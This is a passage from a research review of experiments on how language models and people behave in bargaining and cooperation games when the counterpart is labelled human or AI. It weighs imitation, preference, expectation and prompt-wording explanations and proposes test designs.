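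The cooperative agents always kept their promises, but people still cooperated with them less than with humans. An earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), reports that people broke their own promises 45.2% of the time with humans and 68.2% of the time with the cooperative agents. People can safely exploit a partner who always cooperates, and many evidently did. Only the fair agents, which broke 9.6% of their promises, drew as much cooperation as humans did. People playing with them also expected more cooperation from fellow participants (53.6%, against 37.2% among those playing with humans), so the fair agents may have drawn cooperation partly by changing what seemed normal.

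In most of these experiments, the AI differed from the human opponent in both label and behavior. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) kept behavior closer to constant by using GPT-4 Turbo for every opponent. Its 30 participants played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each of three opponents, introduced as a human, a rule-based program and an LLM. The declared identity still changed how much people cooperated. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the design is close to the labeled games that researchers give to models.

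Experiments disagree on whether people are less generous to machines than to humans. In *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), participants generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents, though they gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) did find a difference. Two players took turns proposing how to split 100 points, which lost value with delay, and proposers offered more to humans than to a GPT-based agent. Telling players that the agent's earnings might affect another participant's pay did not significantly raise proposers' offers, but it made responders more willing to accept unfair offers from the agent.

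The two results are compatible if the true gap in ultimatum offers is small. The gap in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues was 2.8% of the money, which a smaller study could easily miss.

That small gap is also a problem for the imitation explanation. If people offer machines about 3 points less, a model that copied them should do the same, but Gu's models offered AIs 4 to 25 points less. Part of the mismatch may arise because Dvorak and colleagues told participants that a person would receive ChatGPT's earnings. Models may also exaggerate the human patterns they copy. Xie and colleagues offered a choice between a sure $5 and a 46% chance of $10. When the outcome depended on another player's decision, 54% of people took the risk, compared with 29% when it depended on a gamble. GPT-4's personas took it 72% and 21% of the time, a difference about twice as large.

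Models could exaggerate human habits because their answers vary less than people's do. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, human answers in these games tend to form several clusters, while a model's answers usually form one. A habit that only some people have could then appear in nearly all of a model's answers. However, if imitation can include exaggeration, the imitation explanation predicts only the direction of the label effect, not its size. Models also do not always exaggerate, since the AI players in the group-bargaining experiment showed a smaller gap than the human players.

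### Behaving as if human

Gu makes a stronger claim, called "identity internalization": repeated rounds of training on human feedback lead models to behave as if they were human, not just to prefer the outcomes that humans prefer. Such a model would offer a machine less because it treats humans as its own group, whereas a model that only imitates people does so because people in its training text do. The opposing view also relies on in-group favoritism, but it places the model in the group of AIs.

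The claim would explain why the label effect persists when the model has no user, but Gu's responder results fit it badly. A model that behaved as if it were human should protect its own share as people do, whether or not it was acting for a person. Gu's models set a minimum 11 to 26 points lower when they weren't acting for a human. They seem to have treated an AI's share as needing less protection, which suggests that they distinguished the AI's position from a human's.

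Gu's claim that successive rounds of feedback produce a human identity also goes further than the data. Showing this would require following the same model through those rounds. Gu instead compared finished products with older models from another study, and these models differ in size, data and built-in instructions as well as in feedback training.

A model trained on human opinion may not learn to act like a human in these games either. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined what people consider appropriate when a language model plays the dictator and ultimatum games for them. People applied different norms to a machine dividing money than to a human, but they did not object to a machine enforcing norms as a responder. Feedback from such people could move a model away from human behavior when it divides money, but less so when it responds to an offer.

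### What the existing designs cannot separate

All three explanations predict that a finished chat model will give more to a human than to an AI, and most labeled games test only that prediction. The table shows what each explanation predicts if researchers change something other than the label.

| Explanation | In a base model | When the AI's earnings go to a person | When the prompt says the model is an AI |
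|---|---|---|---|
| Training to treat people well | Little or no label effect | Smaller effect | Effect remains |
| Imitation of people | Effect already present | Smaller effect | Effect may weaken, as the text now describes an AI's choices |
| Behaving as if human | Little or no label effect | Smaller effect | Effect weakens or reverses |

Sending the AI's money to a person would test all three explanations together but would not help to choose among them, because each predicts a smaller gap when a person benefits in both cases. If the gap stayed the same size, the model would be reacting to the word "AI" and not to anyone's payoff, which would count against all three as accounts of favor for humans.

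Telling the model that it is an AI would be more informative. Gu's pairings in which an AI proposes on its own behalf come closest to this, and the effect remained there. This is what one would expect if training had taught the models to be considerate toward people. It fits less well with the claim that they behave as if they were human, unless that identity is too deeply ingrained for a prompt to override. Xie and colleagues tested only the opposite case, in which they told every model to be human.

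Comparing base and trained models would best separate imitation from the other two. This is feasible because developers of open models often release both versions, and Hu and colleagues used both kinds in their study of group bias. A base model is not trained to answer questions, so researchers would have to present the game as a text to complete, such as an experiment transcript that stops just before the proposer names an amount. They would need to give the trained version the same transcript so that only the model differs.

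## The view that models respond to how they expect the counterpart to behave

If the label changes only how a model expects the counterpart to behave, then higher offers to humans in bargaining and trust games are weak evidence that the model favors humans. It may offer more because it expects humans to be harder to satisfy.

### One selfish player with two forecasts

Take a proposer in the ultimatum game who wants only money and offers the responder a share s of the total. The proposer keeps 1 − s if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise. If F(s) is the chance that the responder accepts, the proposer can expect to earn

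(1 − s)F(s)

as a share of the total. A higher offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves less to keep. F(s) is also the chance that the responder's minimum acceptable offer is s or lower, so the proposer's forecast amounts to a guess about that minimum.

Suppose the proposer thinks a human's minimum is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 50%. The chance that the human accepts an offer s is then 2s for offers up to 50%, and the proposer expects to earn 2s(1 − s). On average, the proposer earns 18% of the money by offering 10%, 42% by offering 30%, and 50% by offering 50%. An offer of 50% is certain to be accepted, and offering more would only leave the proposer with less, so the best offer is 50%.

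Now suppose the same proposer thinks an AI's minimum lies between 0 and 10%. An offer of 5% succeeds half the time and earns 47.5% on average, while an offer of 10% always succeeds and earns 90%. The best offer is therefore 10%, which produces a label effect of +40 points even though the proposer gives no weight to anyone else's payoff. This is larger than any gap Gu measured, so expectations alone could in principle account for all of them.

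Opposite forecasts would reverse the gap between offers to AIs and offers to humans. If Gemma 3 expected AIs to insist on half and humans to accept very little, its much larger offer to an AI would make sense for a selfish player. This flexibility is also a weakness, because someone who chooses the forecasts after seeing the offers can explain almost any gap. Very generous offers are harder to explain. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a responder's minimum is always below half, so a selfish proposer facing such a responder has no reason to offer more than half. Araujo and Uhlig found that Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself.

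In the trust game, a small difference in expected returns can produce a large difference in the amount sent. Sending makes money only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled sum, so a selfish sender who isn't worried about risk sends either everything or nothing. Suppose this sender has $10 and expects humans to return 35% and AIs 31%. Sending it all would leave the sender with an average of $10.50 from a human but $9.30 from an AI. The sender therefore gives everything to the human and nothing to the AI, a label effect of +100 points from a four-point difference in forecasts. A cautious sender would react less sharply, but Vicuna-33b's 12-point gap would still not require very different expectations. Expecting less from an AI may be accurate, since Dvorak and colleagues found that ChatGPT was much less generous than people about returning money.

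### A game with nothing to give

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game in which players have to predict each other's choices but don't divide money. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone else guesses at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If everyone else guesses 33, the best guess is about 22, and if everyone else guesses 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, at which no player can do better by changing only their own guess.

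Zero is a good guess only against players who will also guess zero. People usually guess between 22 and 33, so zero tends to lose against them. A player who guesses low therefore expects opponents to reason many steps ahead. With many players, the average a player expects is 1.5 times their guess.

Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt described the opponents as humans, as other AI models, or as "AI models like you". Each model answered each prompt 50 times, for 4,200 trials. The table covers the 21 models that Kim classified as distinguishing between the opponents.

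| Opponents | Median guess | Mean guess | Average implied by the median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 20 | 19.0 | 30 |
| Other AI models | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| AI models like the player | 0 | 3.7 | 0 |

Kim selected these 21 models partly because they guessed lower against AIs, but in the full set, 23 of the 28 models also guessed significantly lower against other AIs than against humans. Most of the exceptions were older or smaller models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had a median guess of 50 against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano had a median of 0.

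Regard for the humans is a poor explanation of the gap, because a higher guess gives them nothing. The models seem to expect AIs to reason further than people do. People apparently expect this too. Teo (2026) reports in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that participants in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people.

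Kim goes further and concludes that these models are self-aware and rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, but the evidence for that ranking is thinner. Changing "other AI models" to "AI models like you" lowered the models' median guesses by an average of only 1.15 points. A model could also lower its guess without rating itself highly, since an opponent that reasons the same way should reach the same answer.

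If models also expect AIs to be rational in games with money, the label effect should usually be positive. A selfish player who expects AIs to accept any positive offer and return nothing should offer and send them less, which is the direction Gu and Xie and colleagues found. GPT-5 mini, which was tested in both Kim's experiment and Araujo and Uhlig's, fits this account well. Its median guess was 22 against humans and 0 against AIs, and it offered a person nearly twice as much as it offered an AI.

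However, the wording of Kim's prompts gives reason for caution about the result. Kim asks how the model would approach its guess "considering you're playing against humans", which tells it to take the label into account. Prompts for most money games mention the counterpart without this instruction. Kim also prints the AI prompt as saying "other AI models" but describes it in the results as "advanced AI models". If the prompt included the word "advanced", it suggested that the opponents were skilled.

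The models may also have remembered an answer instead of making a forecast. This game is a standard textbook example, with 0 given as the answer for rational players and higher numbers as what people choose. A model could associate "AI" with 0 and "humans" with the higher numbers. Teo argues that models retrieve solutions to well-known games from their training text. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) similarly argues that a model's depth of reasoning depends mainly on the kind of game it recognizes. It also reports that models keep the same depth throughout a repeated game, whereas a player who was forecasting others' choices should adjust after seeing them.

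Neither explanation involves regard for the counterpart. A belief that AIs are more rational should affect offers even in an unfamiliar game, while a remembered answer probably would not. In the group-bargaining experiment, the gap between offers to humans and AIs hardly changed over ten rounds. This raises doubt about whether expectations explain the gap, because experience should have reduced it if it came from a mistaken forecast. The gap could have lasted, however, if opponents with the two labels really did behave differently.

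### Taking away the veto

Recipients can reject an offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game, so comparing the two can show how much of a label effect comes from expectations. Suppose a model gives counterparts labeled human 15 points more than those labeled AI in the ultimatum game, and 5 points more in the dictator game. About 10 points would then come from expecting humans to reject more offers, and 5 from something else, such as greater regard for humans. The subtraction is only approximate, because a model that already gives everyone half in the dictator game has little reason to offer more when the recipient can reject the offer.

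The direction of the change is easier to predict than its size. A veto gives players no reason to offer less, whether they are selfish or generous, as long as responders are at least as likely to accept a larger offer as a smaller one. For example, a dictator who prefers to give 40% would gain nothing by offering 20% as a proposer, because they would like that split less and run a greater risk that both sides get nothing.

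Polachek and colleagues tested this on ten models, using instructions from an earlier experiment with people in Northeast India. The five sums ranged from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The table shows the average percentage each model gave away, with each sum weighted equally.

| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
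| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

(The model names are those in the paper's text. Its appendix lists GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in place of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so the exact versions are uncertain.)

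The view remains plausible for the five models that offered more when the responder could refuse. Opus 4.1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, where the recipient has to accept, so most of its ultimatum offer looks like an attempt to avoid rejection. GPT-4 gave nearly half in the dictator game but less than a quarter when the responder could refuse. If a model like GPT-4 offered more to humans than to AIs, an attempt to avoid rejection would be a poor explanation.

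Newer models were somewhat more likely to pass, with exceptions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the ten, usually passed, and Sonnet 4.5 failed on average. Sonnet 4.5 did pass at one sum, 2,000 rupees, where it gave 20% as a dictator and offered 40% as a proposer.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models fail to distinguish a game with a veto from one without. But their prompts could instead explain the result. In both games, they told the model that giving as little as possible would earn it the most money. In the ultimatum game, they also explained at length that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. Models that followed this argument would have lowered their ultimatum offers even if they understood the veto. In their regression, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 points when the prompt ended by repeating the instruction to answer as a human, so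 at least one model's result was sensitive to the instructions.

An earlier experiment with different prompts found the same reversal. Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, asked text-davinci-003 to advise people on dividing €10. It recommended giving €6.44 on average in the dictator game but offering €4.13 in the ultimatum game. The difference persisted when they changed the temperature. The same model gave more to AIs in Johnson and Obradovich's experiment, although there it was dividing its own tokens instead of giving advice.

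These results show that a model's ultimatum offer may not reflect a sensible forecast of rejection, so researchers have to check each model. Polachek and colleagues described the counterpart only as "another participant", so their results show whether a model reacts to a veto but not whether it expects humans and AIs to use the veto differently. Having models play both games with counterparts labeled human and with counterparts labeled AI would test that.

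### The reasons models write down

Models' rationales for their offers often cite the risk of rejection. Many of those that Araujo and Uhlig collected recommended giving up money to make acceptance more likely. In the revised abstract of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the most generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". In an earlier version, they were more cautious and warned that a rationale does not reliably show that the model reached its offer through coherent optimization.

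One of their examples supports the caution. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was advising a person who had $10 to divide with an AI. It recommended keeping $1 and offering $9 to maximize the chance of getting something. But for a player who wants money, a certain $1 is better than proposing an even split only if the AI would accept that split less than one time in five. When Mistral was the responder, the minimum share it would accept averaged just under half, so it would often have accepted an even split.

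The rationale may still describe how the model chose its offer. A player who wanted only to have its offer accepted would maximize the chance of acceptance, F(s), rather than its expected payoff, (1 − s)F(s), and could end up giving away nearly everything. In that case, both the player's forecast and its unusual goal would help explain the offer. Araujo and Uhlig also found rationales in which the model misunderstood the game. Some recommended tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, although there was only one round. Others kept citing fairness even when the model's offers moved away from an even split as the sum or the opponent changed.

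The offers can also be compared with those that would have earned the most. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that humans would accept 25% and that an AI would accept the model's own average minimum. On these assumptions, every model gave up a significant share of its potential earnings, generally more against humans. The five newer models in Gu's paper gave up between 25% and 63%. Both papers conclude that the models do not maximize their earnings.

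That conclusion depends on what the models believed. A proposer who offers 45% to someone who would accept 25% keeps 55% instead of 75%, giving up about 27% of the possible earnings. The proposer may be generous, or may be selfish and mistakenly believe that people reject anything lower. The calculation uses the researchers' assumption about the responder instead of the model's own forecast, so it cannot separate these two explanations.

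Longer reasoning does not necessarily make the motive clearer. Polachek and colleagues print two of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, the text it produces before answering, from games over 20 rupees. In the longer one, the model considers offering 1, 5, 8 and 10 rupees. It recalls that people often reject offers below 20%, notes that the instructions recommend the minimum, tries to work out what answer the user wants, and settles on 5. The possibility of rejection comes up throughout the trace but doesn't determine the number the model chooses. The attempt to guess what the user wants involves an expectation about the experimenter, not the counterpart.

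Other researchers have compared models' explanations with their choices more systematically. Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi (2026), in *Belief-Desire-Intention Dynamics in Language Models via the p-Beauty Contest*, had models play repeated rounds of a guessing game like Kim's. Prompting the models to state their beliefs, desires and intentions revealed inconsistencies that were not visible in the guesses alone. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) used a simpler format for the ultimatum game. Proposers had to choose a description of their strategy from a list ranging from very greedy to very generous, which makes it easy to check the description against the offer.

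A better test of expectations would ask models to predict the counterpart's behavior as a number. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) asked models what they would do in trust and ultimatum games and what they believed the other player would do, but did not tell them whether that player was human or AI. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) asked models playing personas how much they would send to three types of receiver, each with a different limit on how much it returned.

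Adding human and AI labels to these designs would test the view directly. Researchers could ask a model, in a separate conversation, how likely a human and an AI are to accept each possible offer, then use the answers as F(s) to calculate the offer a selfish player would make. If the calculation gave 30% for a human and the model offered 50%, its stated forecast would leave 20 points unexplained. A stated forecast may differ from whatever influences the choice, but a numerical forecast is easier to test than a general remark about rejection.

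Evidence from inside a model doesn't rely on the reasons the model gives for its choices. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examined Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, while it played the dictator game under generous and selfish personas. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler components, to find the components that differed most between the two personas. They then pushed the model's activity in the generous or selfish direction without a persona.

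Pushing the model toward generosity or selfishness changed its behavior in all four games. In the trust game, it sent an average of 16.4% of the endowment without a push, 43.2% with the generous push and 2.8% with the selfish one. The same push had a negligible effect on three reasoning puzzles with numerical answers, so it was not just making the model write larger numbers. So something that influences gifts in the dictator game, where there is no response to forecast, also influences choices in the strategic games. This is evidence against the idea that expectations explain everything a model does in those games.

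The push toward generosity may not have made the model care more about the other player's payoff, though, because it also raised the minimum offer the model would accept as a responder. Greater concern for the proposer's payoff should have lowered that minimum, whereas a stronger attachment to equal splits would raise it. The experiment did not label counterparts as human or AI. Adding those labels would show whether they shift the same internal activity or affect offers in some other way.

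### Label effects without a forecast

The recipient in a one-shot dictator game has no chance to respond, so different expectations about how humans and AIs would respond cannot explain a label effect there, such as text-davinci-003's larger gifts to AIs. Even if the model expected AIs to make better use of tokens, that belief would affect its gifts only if it cared about the recipient or how the recipient used the tokens.

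Responders in the ultimatum game pose a similar problem. A responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer from anyone, yet Araujo and Uhlig found that the minimum acceptable offer varied with whether the proposer was a human or an AI. The game ends once the responder accepts or refuses, so there is no later move to predict. A model might treat its minimum as a demand that could persuade the proposer to offer more, but the prompt does not indicate that the proposer will learn it.

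A broader version of the view could include beliefs about why the proposer made an offer. A model might regard a low offer from a person as deliberately unfair and the same offer from an AI as the output of a program. Schmidt and colleagues designed a comparison that could test this. In one version, a responder decides whether to reject an unfair proposal. In the other, nobody has made a proposal, and the player chooses between the same unequal split and nothing for either side. If a model refuses the split more often in the first version, it is reacting to the proposal as well as to the inequality. Running the comparison with both labels would show whether that reaction depends on who made the proposal. But different beliefs about humans and AIs would not explain why a selfish player punishes an unfair proposer, because a responder who gives up money to do so must want something besides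 money.

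## The view that the difference comes from the wording of the prompt

The other three views assume that something about the model stays the same across prompts, such as a preference or a belief about how humans and AIs behave. According to the fourth view, the model may have nothing this stable. A language model learns to continue text, and different wordings of the same game resemble different kinds of text, such as a textbook exercise, a psychology experiment or a story about robots. The word "AI" could lead to a smaller gift in one of these and a larger gift in another. An experiment with a single wording would then measure a real difference, but only for that wording.

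One way to state the disagreement is to split the label effect under a wording w into two parts:

d(w) = D + e(w)

D is the part of the difference that all wordings share, and e(w) is what the wording w adds or subtracts. The other views require a model's D to be clearly positive or negative. On the wording view, D is close to zero, or so small relative to the variation in e(w) that any one result is almost as likely to be positive as negative.

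Even strong sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself support this view. Suppose a rewording raises a model's gift to a human from 30% to 45% and its gift to an AI from 20% to 35%. The model has become much more generous, but its label effect, e(w), is +10 points under both wordings. Only a change in that effect would support the view, and most experiments on prompt sensitivity can't detect one because they describe the counterpart in just one way.

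### "Another AI agent" or the model's own name

Long and Teplica varied both the partner's description and the rest of the prompt. In their 20-round public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3. Some prompts called the partner "another AI agent", and others gave the partner the model's own name, as if the model were playing itself. No prompt described the partner as human, so the experiment cannot compare human and AI labels, but it shows how much the response to a partner's identity can depend on the rest of the prompt.

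Long and Teplica also assigned each model a cooperative instruction ("Prioritize collective welfare"), a selfish one ("Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff") or neither. They ran 100 games for each of the nine pairings of instructions under each description. For the three pairings in which both players had the same instruction, the table shows how a model's average contribution, out of 10 points per round, changed when its own name replaced "another AI agent".

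| Model | Both cooperative, Study 1 | Both cooperative, Study 2 | Both neutral, Study 1 | Both neutral, Study 2 | Both selfish, Study 1 | Both selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

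In Study 1, the own-name description lowered contributions when both models had cooperative instructions and raised them when both had selfish ones. The paper's text reports a fall for selfish pairs in one place, but its table shows a rise. With neutral instructions, the change was about half a point or less. The largest change in any pairing was about 4 points, for a selfish Qwen3 playing a cooperative Llama 4.

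Under the own-name prompt, models gave less in the cooperative condition and more in the selfish one. A fixed attitude toward copies of itself would not alone make a model do both. It looks more as if the own-name prompt weakened whatever instruction the model had, and the prompts printed in the appendix may explain why. In the "another AI agent" version, the instruction comes first. In the own-name version, the cooperative instruction comes after the sentence naming the partner, and the selfish instruction is missing. If the models received the prompts as printed, the "selfish" players may have given more under their own name because nothing told them to be selfish. The cooperative and selfish own-name prompts also describe the partner as "one other AI agent", so those models read two descriptions of the partner, while models with neutral instructions read only their own name.

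In Study 2, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, dropped the duplicate sentence, included the selfish instruction in the own-name version, stopped reminding models before each round whom they were playing, and no longer asked for reasoning. The last change alone could affect the results. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compares models with and without explicit reasoning in six games and finds that the reasoning models cooperate less.

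Across the nine pairings and four models, 32 of the 36 differences became smaller. Their average size fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and 14 changed sign. A selfish Claude Sonnet 4 facing a cooperative GPT-4o, for example, went from contributing 3.85 points more under its own name to contributing 0.32 points less. Many of the Study 2 differences, though, are so close to zero that their signs mean little. Long and Teplica describe the differences as conserved and slightly less pronounced, which understates the change.

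One result survived the rewording. When GPT-4o or Qwen3 had the cooperative instruction, it contributed less under its own name in both studies, whatever its partner's instruction. The increases for selfish players, however, mostly vanished or reversed, as they would if the missing instruction had caused them.

Averages over 20 rounds also mix a model's response to the description with its response to the other player. In Study 1, Llama 4's changes followed Qwen3's instruction more closely than its own. They were negative in all three pairings with a cooperative Qwen3 and positive in all three with a selfish one. Llama 4 may have been matching a partner whose contributions had changed. It did not show a gap of 2 to 3 points in the first round, when there were no earlier contributions to match, but the other three models did.

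In Study 3, four copies of the same model actually played each other, all with the same instruction, in 50 games under each description. With cooperative instructions, the own-name description now raised contributions, by up to about 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Llama 4. Qwen3 also gave more in the first five rounds. With selfish instructions, Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more under its own name, Llama 4 gave less, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. None of GPT-4o's differences were significant.

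The decrease under cooperative instructions had become an increase for three of the four models. But Study 3 also raised the number of players from two to four, which makes contributing a bigger loss for the giver, so the reversal cannot be attributed to wording alone.

### When different words mean different things

Naming the model itself as the counterpart also gives it information, because a player has reason to expect a copy of itself to choose as it does. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that models can make some use of knowing they are playing copies of themselves, but only in games that reward matching choices, in which it includes the public goods game.

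In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the cooperator earned 0.

Suppose a player believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2s on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating earns more when s is above one half. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the total for both players. A description of the partner can therefore change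 a model's choice even if the model has no regard for the partner.

Kundu and colleagues first used a simpler sentence, "you are X% similar to your opponent", which models interpreted in at least three ways. Some took it to mean an unspecified likeness, such as similar style or values. Others took it as the chance that the two answers would be correlated, or that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. These readings call for different choices, so the researchers revised the sentence until most models read it the same way.

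The labels in most economic games are at least as vague. "Another AI" could mean a copy of the model, a simple program or a rival company's product. If a model treats two wordings as descriptions of different counterparts, different gifts don't show that it responds arbitrarily, but the experimenter has not repeated the comparison with the same two counterparts.

Kundu and colleagues also reworded the prompt without changing the information, for example by replacing "90% similar" with "10% different". Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed, and GPT-5.4 mini still defected at every level. DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated slightly less. Gemma 4 31B now cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had cooperated up to 70% of the time under the original wording, now always defected. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only ten answers per decision, but where the rewording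 made a difference, it consistently reduced cooperation, so the word "different" itself seems to have had an effect.

### How far gifts move

The dictator game allows a simpler test. *Benevolent Dictators?* reports one in which researchers gave each of eight models ten neutral wordings of the task, repeating each wording ten times. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit, with eight versions of each. The system prompts included a blank one, short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant", and long ones from commercial chatbots.

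Most models usually split the money evenly. DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3 Haiku rarely gave much more or less than half, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 mini and, to a lesser extent, Mixtral were erratic. The amount Gemini gave depended on small differences between the neutral wordings, and it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency. The short system prompts made little difference to most models, but DeepSeek's long system prompt made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous.

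For a model like Gemini, a difference between two labels could easily come from an incidental feature of the words. But the recipient was always described as "a participant" or something similar, so the experiment measured changes in generosity, not changes in the gap between labels. Even the steady models might have a label effect, for example giving half to an unspecified participant but less to one labeled AI.

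Larger changes in the story have larger effects. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business setting with one about friends sharing, using published results for three models in four games with fixed payoffs. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher in the friends version, even after a cautious adjustment, which is more than any label effect Gu measured. A prompt that calls humans "participants" and AIs "agents" might also introduce a small difference in setting of this kind.

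The language of the prompt can also affect how models play. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a ten-round public goods game often fell faster with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' responses to higher stakes also varied with the prompt's language. However, the Arabic and Chinese versions of that prompt worded the player's objective differently, so the effects of translation and rewording are hard to separate.

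Small changes in wording can have large effects partly because models tend to choose from a few standard answers. Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, ran 10,000 dictator games with each of ten models and found that most gifts were either nothing or half. Suppose a model gives half in 40 replies out of 100 and nothing in the rest, for an average of 20%. A rewording that changes another 20 replies from nothing to half raises the average to 30%. A slight rewording may be enough to do this because the model may have been nearly undecided between the two answers. Labeling the counterpart human or AI could have the same effect under one wording and almost no effect under another, where the model already gives half every time.

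### The case that the direction is not arbitrary

Sensitivity to wording is a good reason to distrust the size of a label effect, but it doesn't show that the direction is random. If one prompt gives +25 points, we shouldn't expect a reworded prompt to give +25 too, but that doesn't make −25 just as likely.

Human generosity depends on framing too. People give less in a dictator game when the instructions also allow them to take money from the recipient, and they give more to someone they know or expect to meet. Economists usually conclude that people's social preferences depend on the situation, not that people have none, and they look for effects that recur across situations. Researchers could similarly test whether a counterpart's label changes a model's gifts in the same direction across differently worded prompts, even if by different amounts.

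Ma's experiments partly test this view. Each trial gave the model a random human persona, with nine demographic traits and one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The prompt described the recipient as a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterward, and in some trials the dictator could take money as well as give it. Ma then compared each cue's effect on the models with its usual effect on people. The table shows how many of the ten models had each result.

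| Cue | Same direction as in people | Opposite direction | No significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator will meet the stranger afterward | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dictator may also take money | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Recipient is a friend | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Persona's education | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Size of the sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Persona is married | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Persona's age | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Ma concludes that the models' resemblance to people follows no clear pattern. This is fair for age, marriage and the size of the sum, but the two cues about the recipient and the option to take money never had a significant effect in the wrong direction. Small samples may also explain some of the missing effects. Ma excluded trials in which the model got the payoffs wrong, which left only 535 for the smallest Qwen model and 773 for the smallest Phi model, compared with more than 9,000 for GPT-4o.

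If models treat "human" and "AI" as they treat "friend" and "stranger", a label effect could vary in size and still have a reliable sign. If the labels work more like the persona's marital status, the wording view is closer to the truth. Ma's results can't show which comparison is right, because every recipient was a person. Ma also used only one sentence for each description of the recipient, so the results agree across models and personas but were not tested across paraphrases. In a second version of the experiment, Ma asked models to predict what a person with the given traits would do. The results were similar, which is some evidence that the pattern does not depend on one form of the task.

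Other patterns have also kept their direction when the prompt changed. In the English and Vietnamese public goods games, contributions rose with the multiplier in both languages and for all three models tested. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that open models did not adjust as people do when partners changed between rounds, and that some cooperated almost all the time. This difference from people remained when the researchers described the game in terms of blue and yellow, and when they used instructions meant to discourage game-theoretic reasoning. Neither result involves a human or AI label, but both count against the general claim that a model's behavior in a game reflects only the wording of the prompt.

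### Rewordings that would decide

To find out whether D is zero, researchers would have to measure the label effect under many wordings of one game, preferably the dictator game. They would write each version twice, once with "a human participant" and once with "an AI participant", and keep every other word the same. The versions should differ in ways that ought not to matter, such as sentence order, currency and whether the text refers to a game, a task or a decision. Changing the stakes is a separate test, because it alters the game as well as the text, and label effects can change sign when the stakes change.

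If the difference depends on the wording of the prompt, the sample size is the number of wordings, not the number of replies. Ten wordings with 50 replies per label produce 1,000 replies but only ten observations of the direction of the difference. If each wording were equally likely to favor either label, all ten would favor the same label in about one experiment in 500, and at least nine would in about one in 47. With four wordings, the number Chen used in tests of human and AI labels, all four would favor the same label by chance in one experiment in eight.

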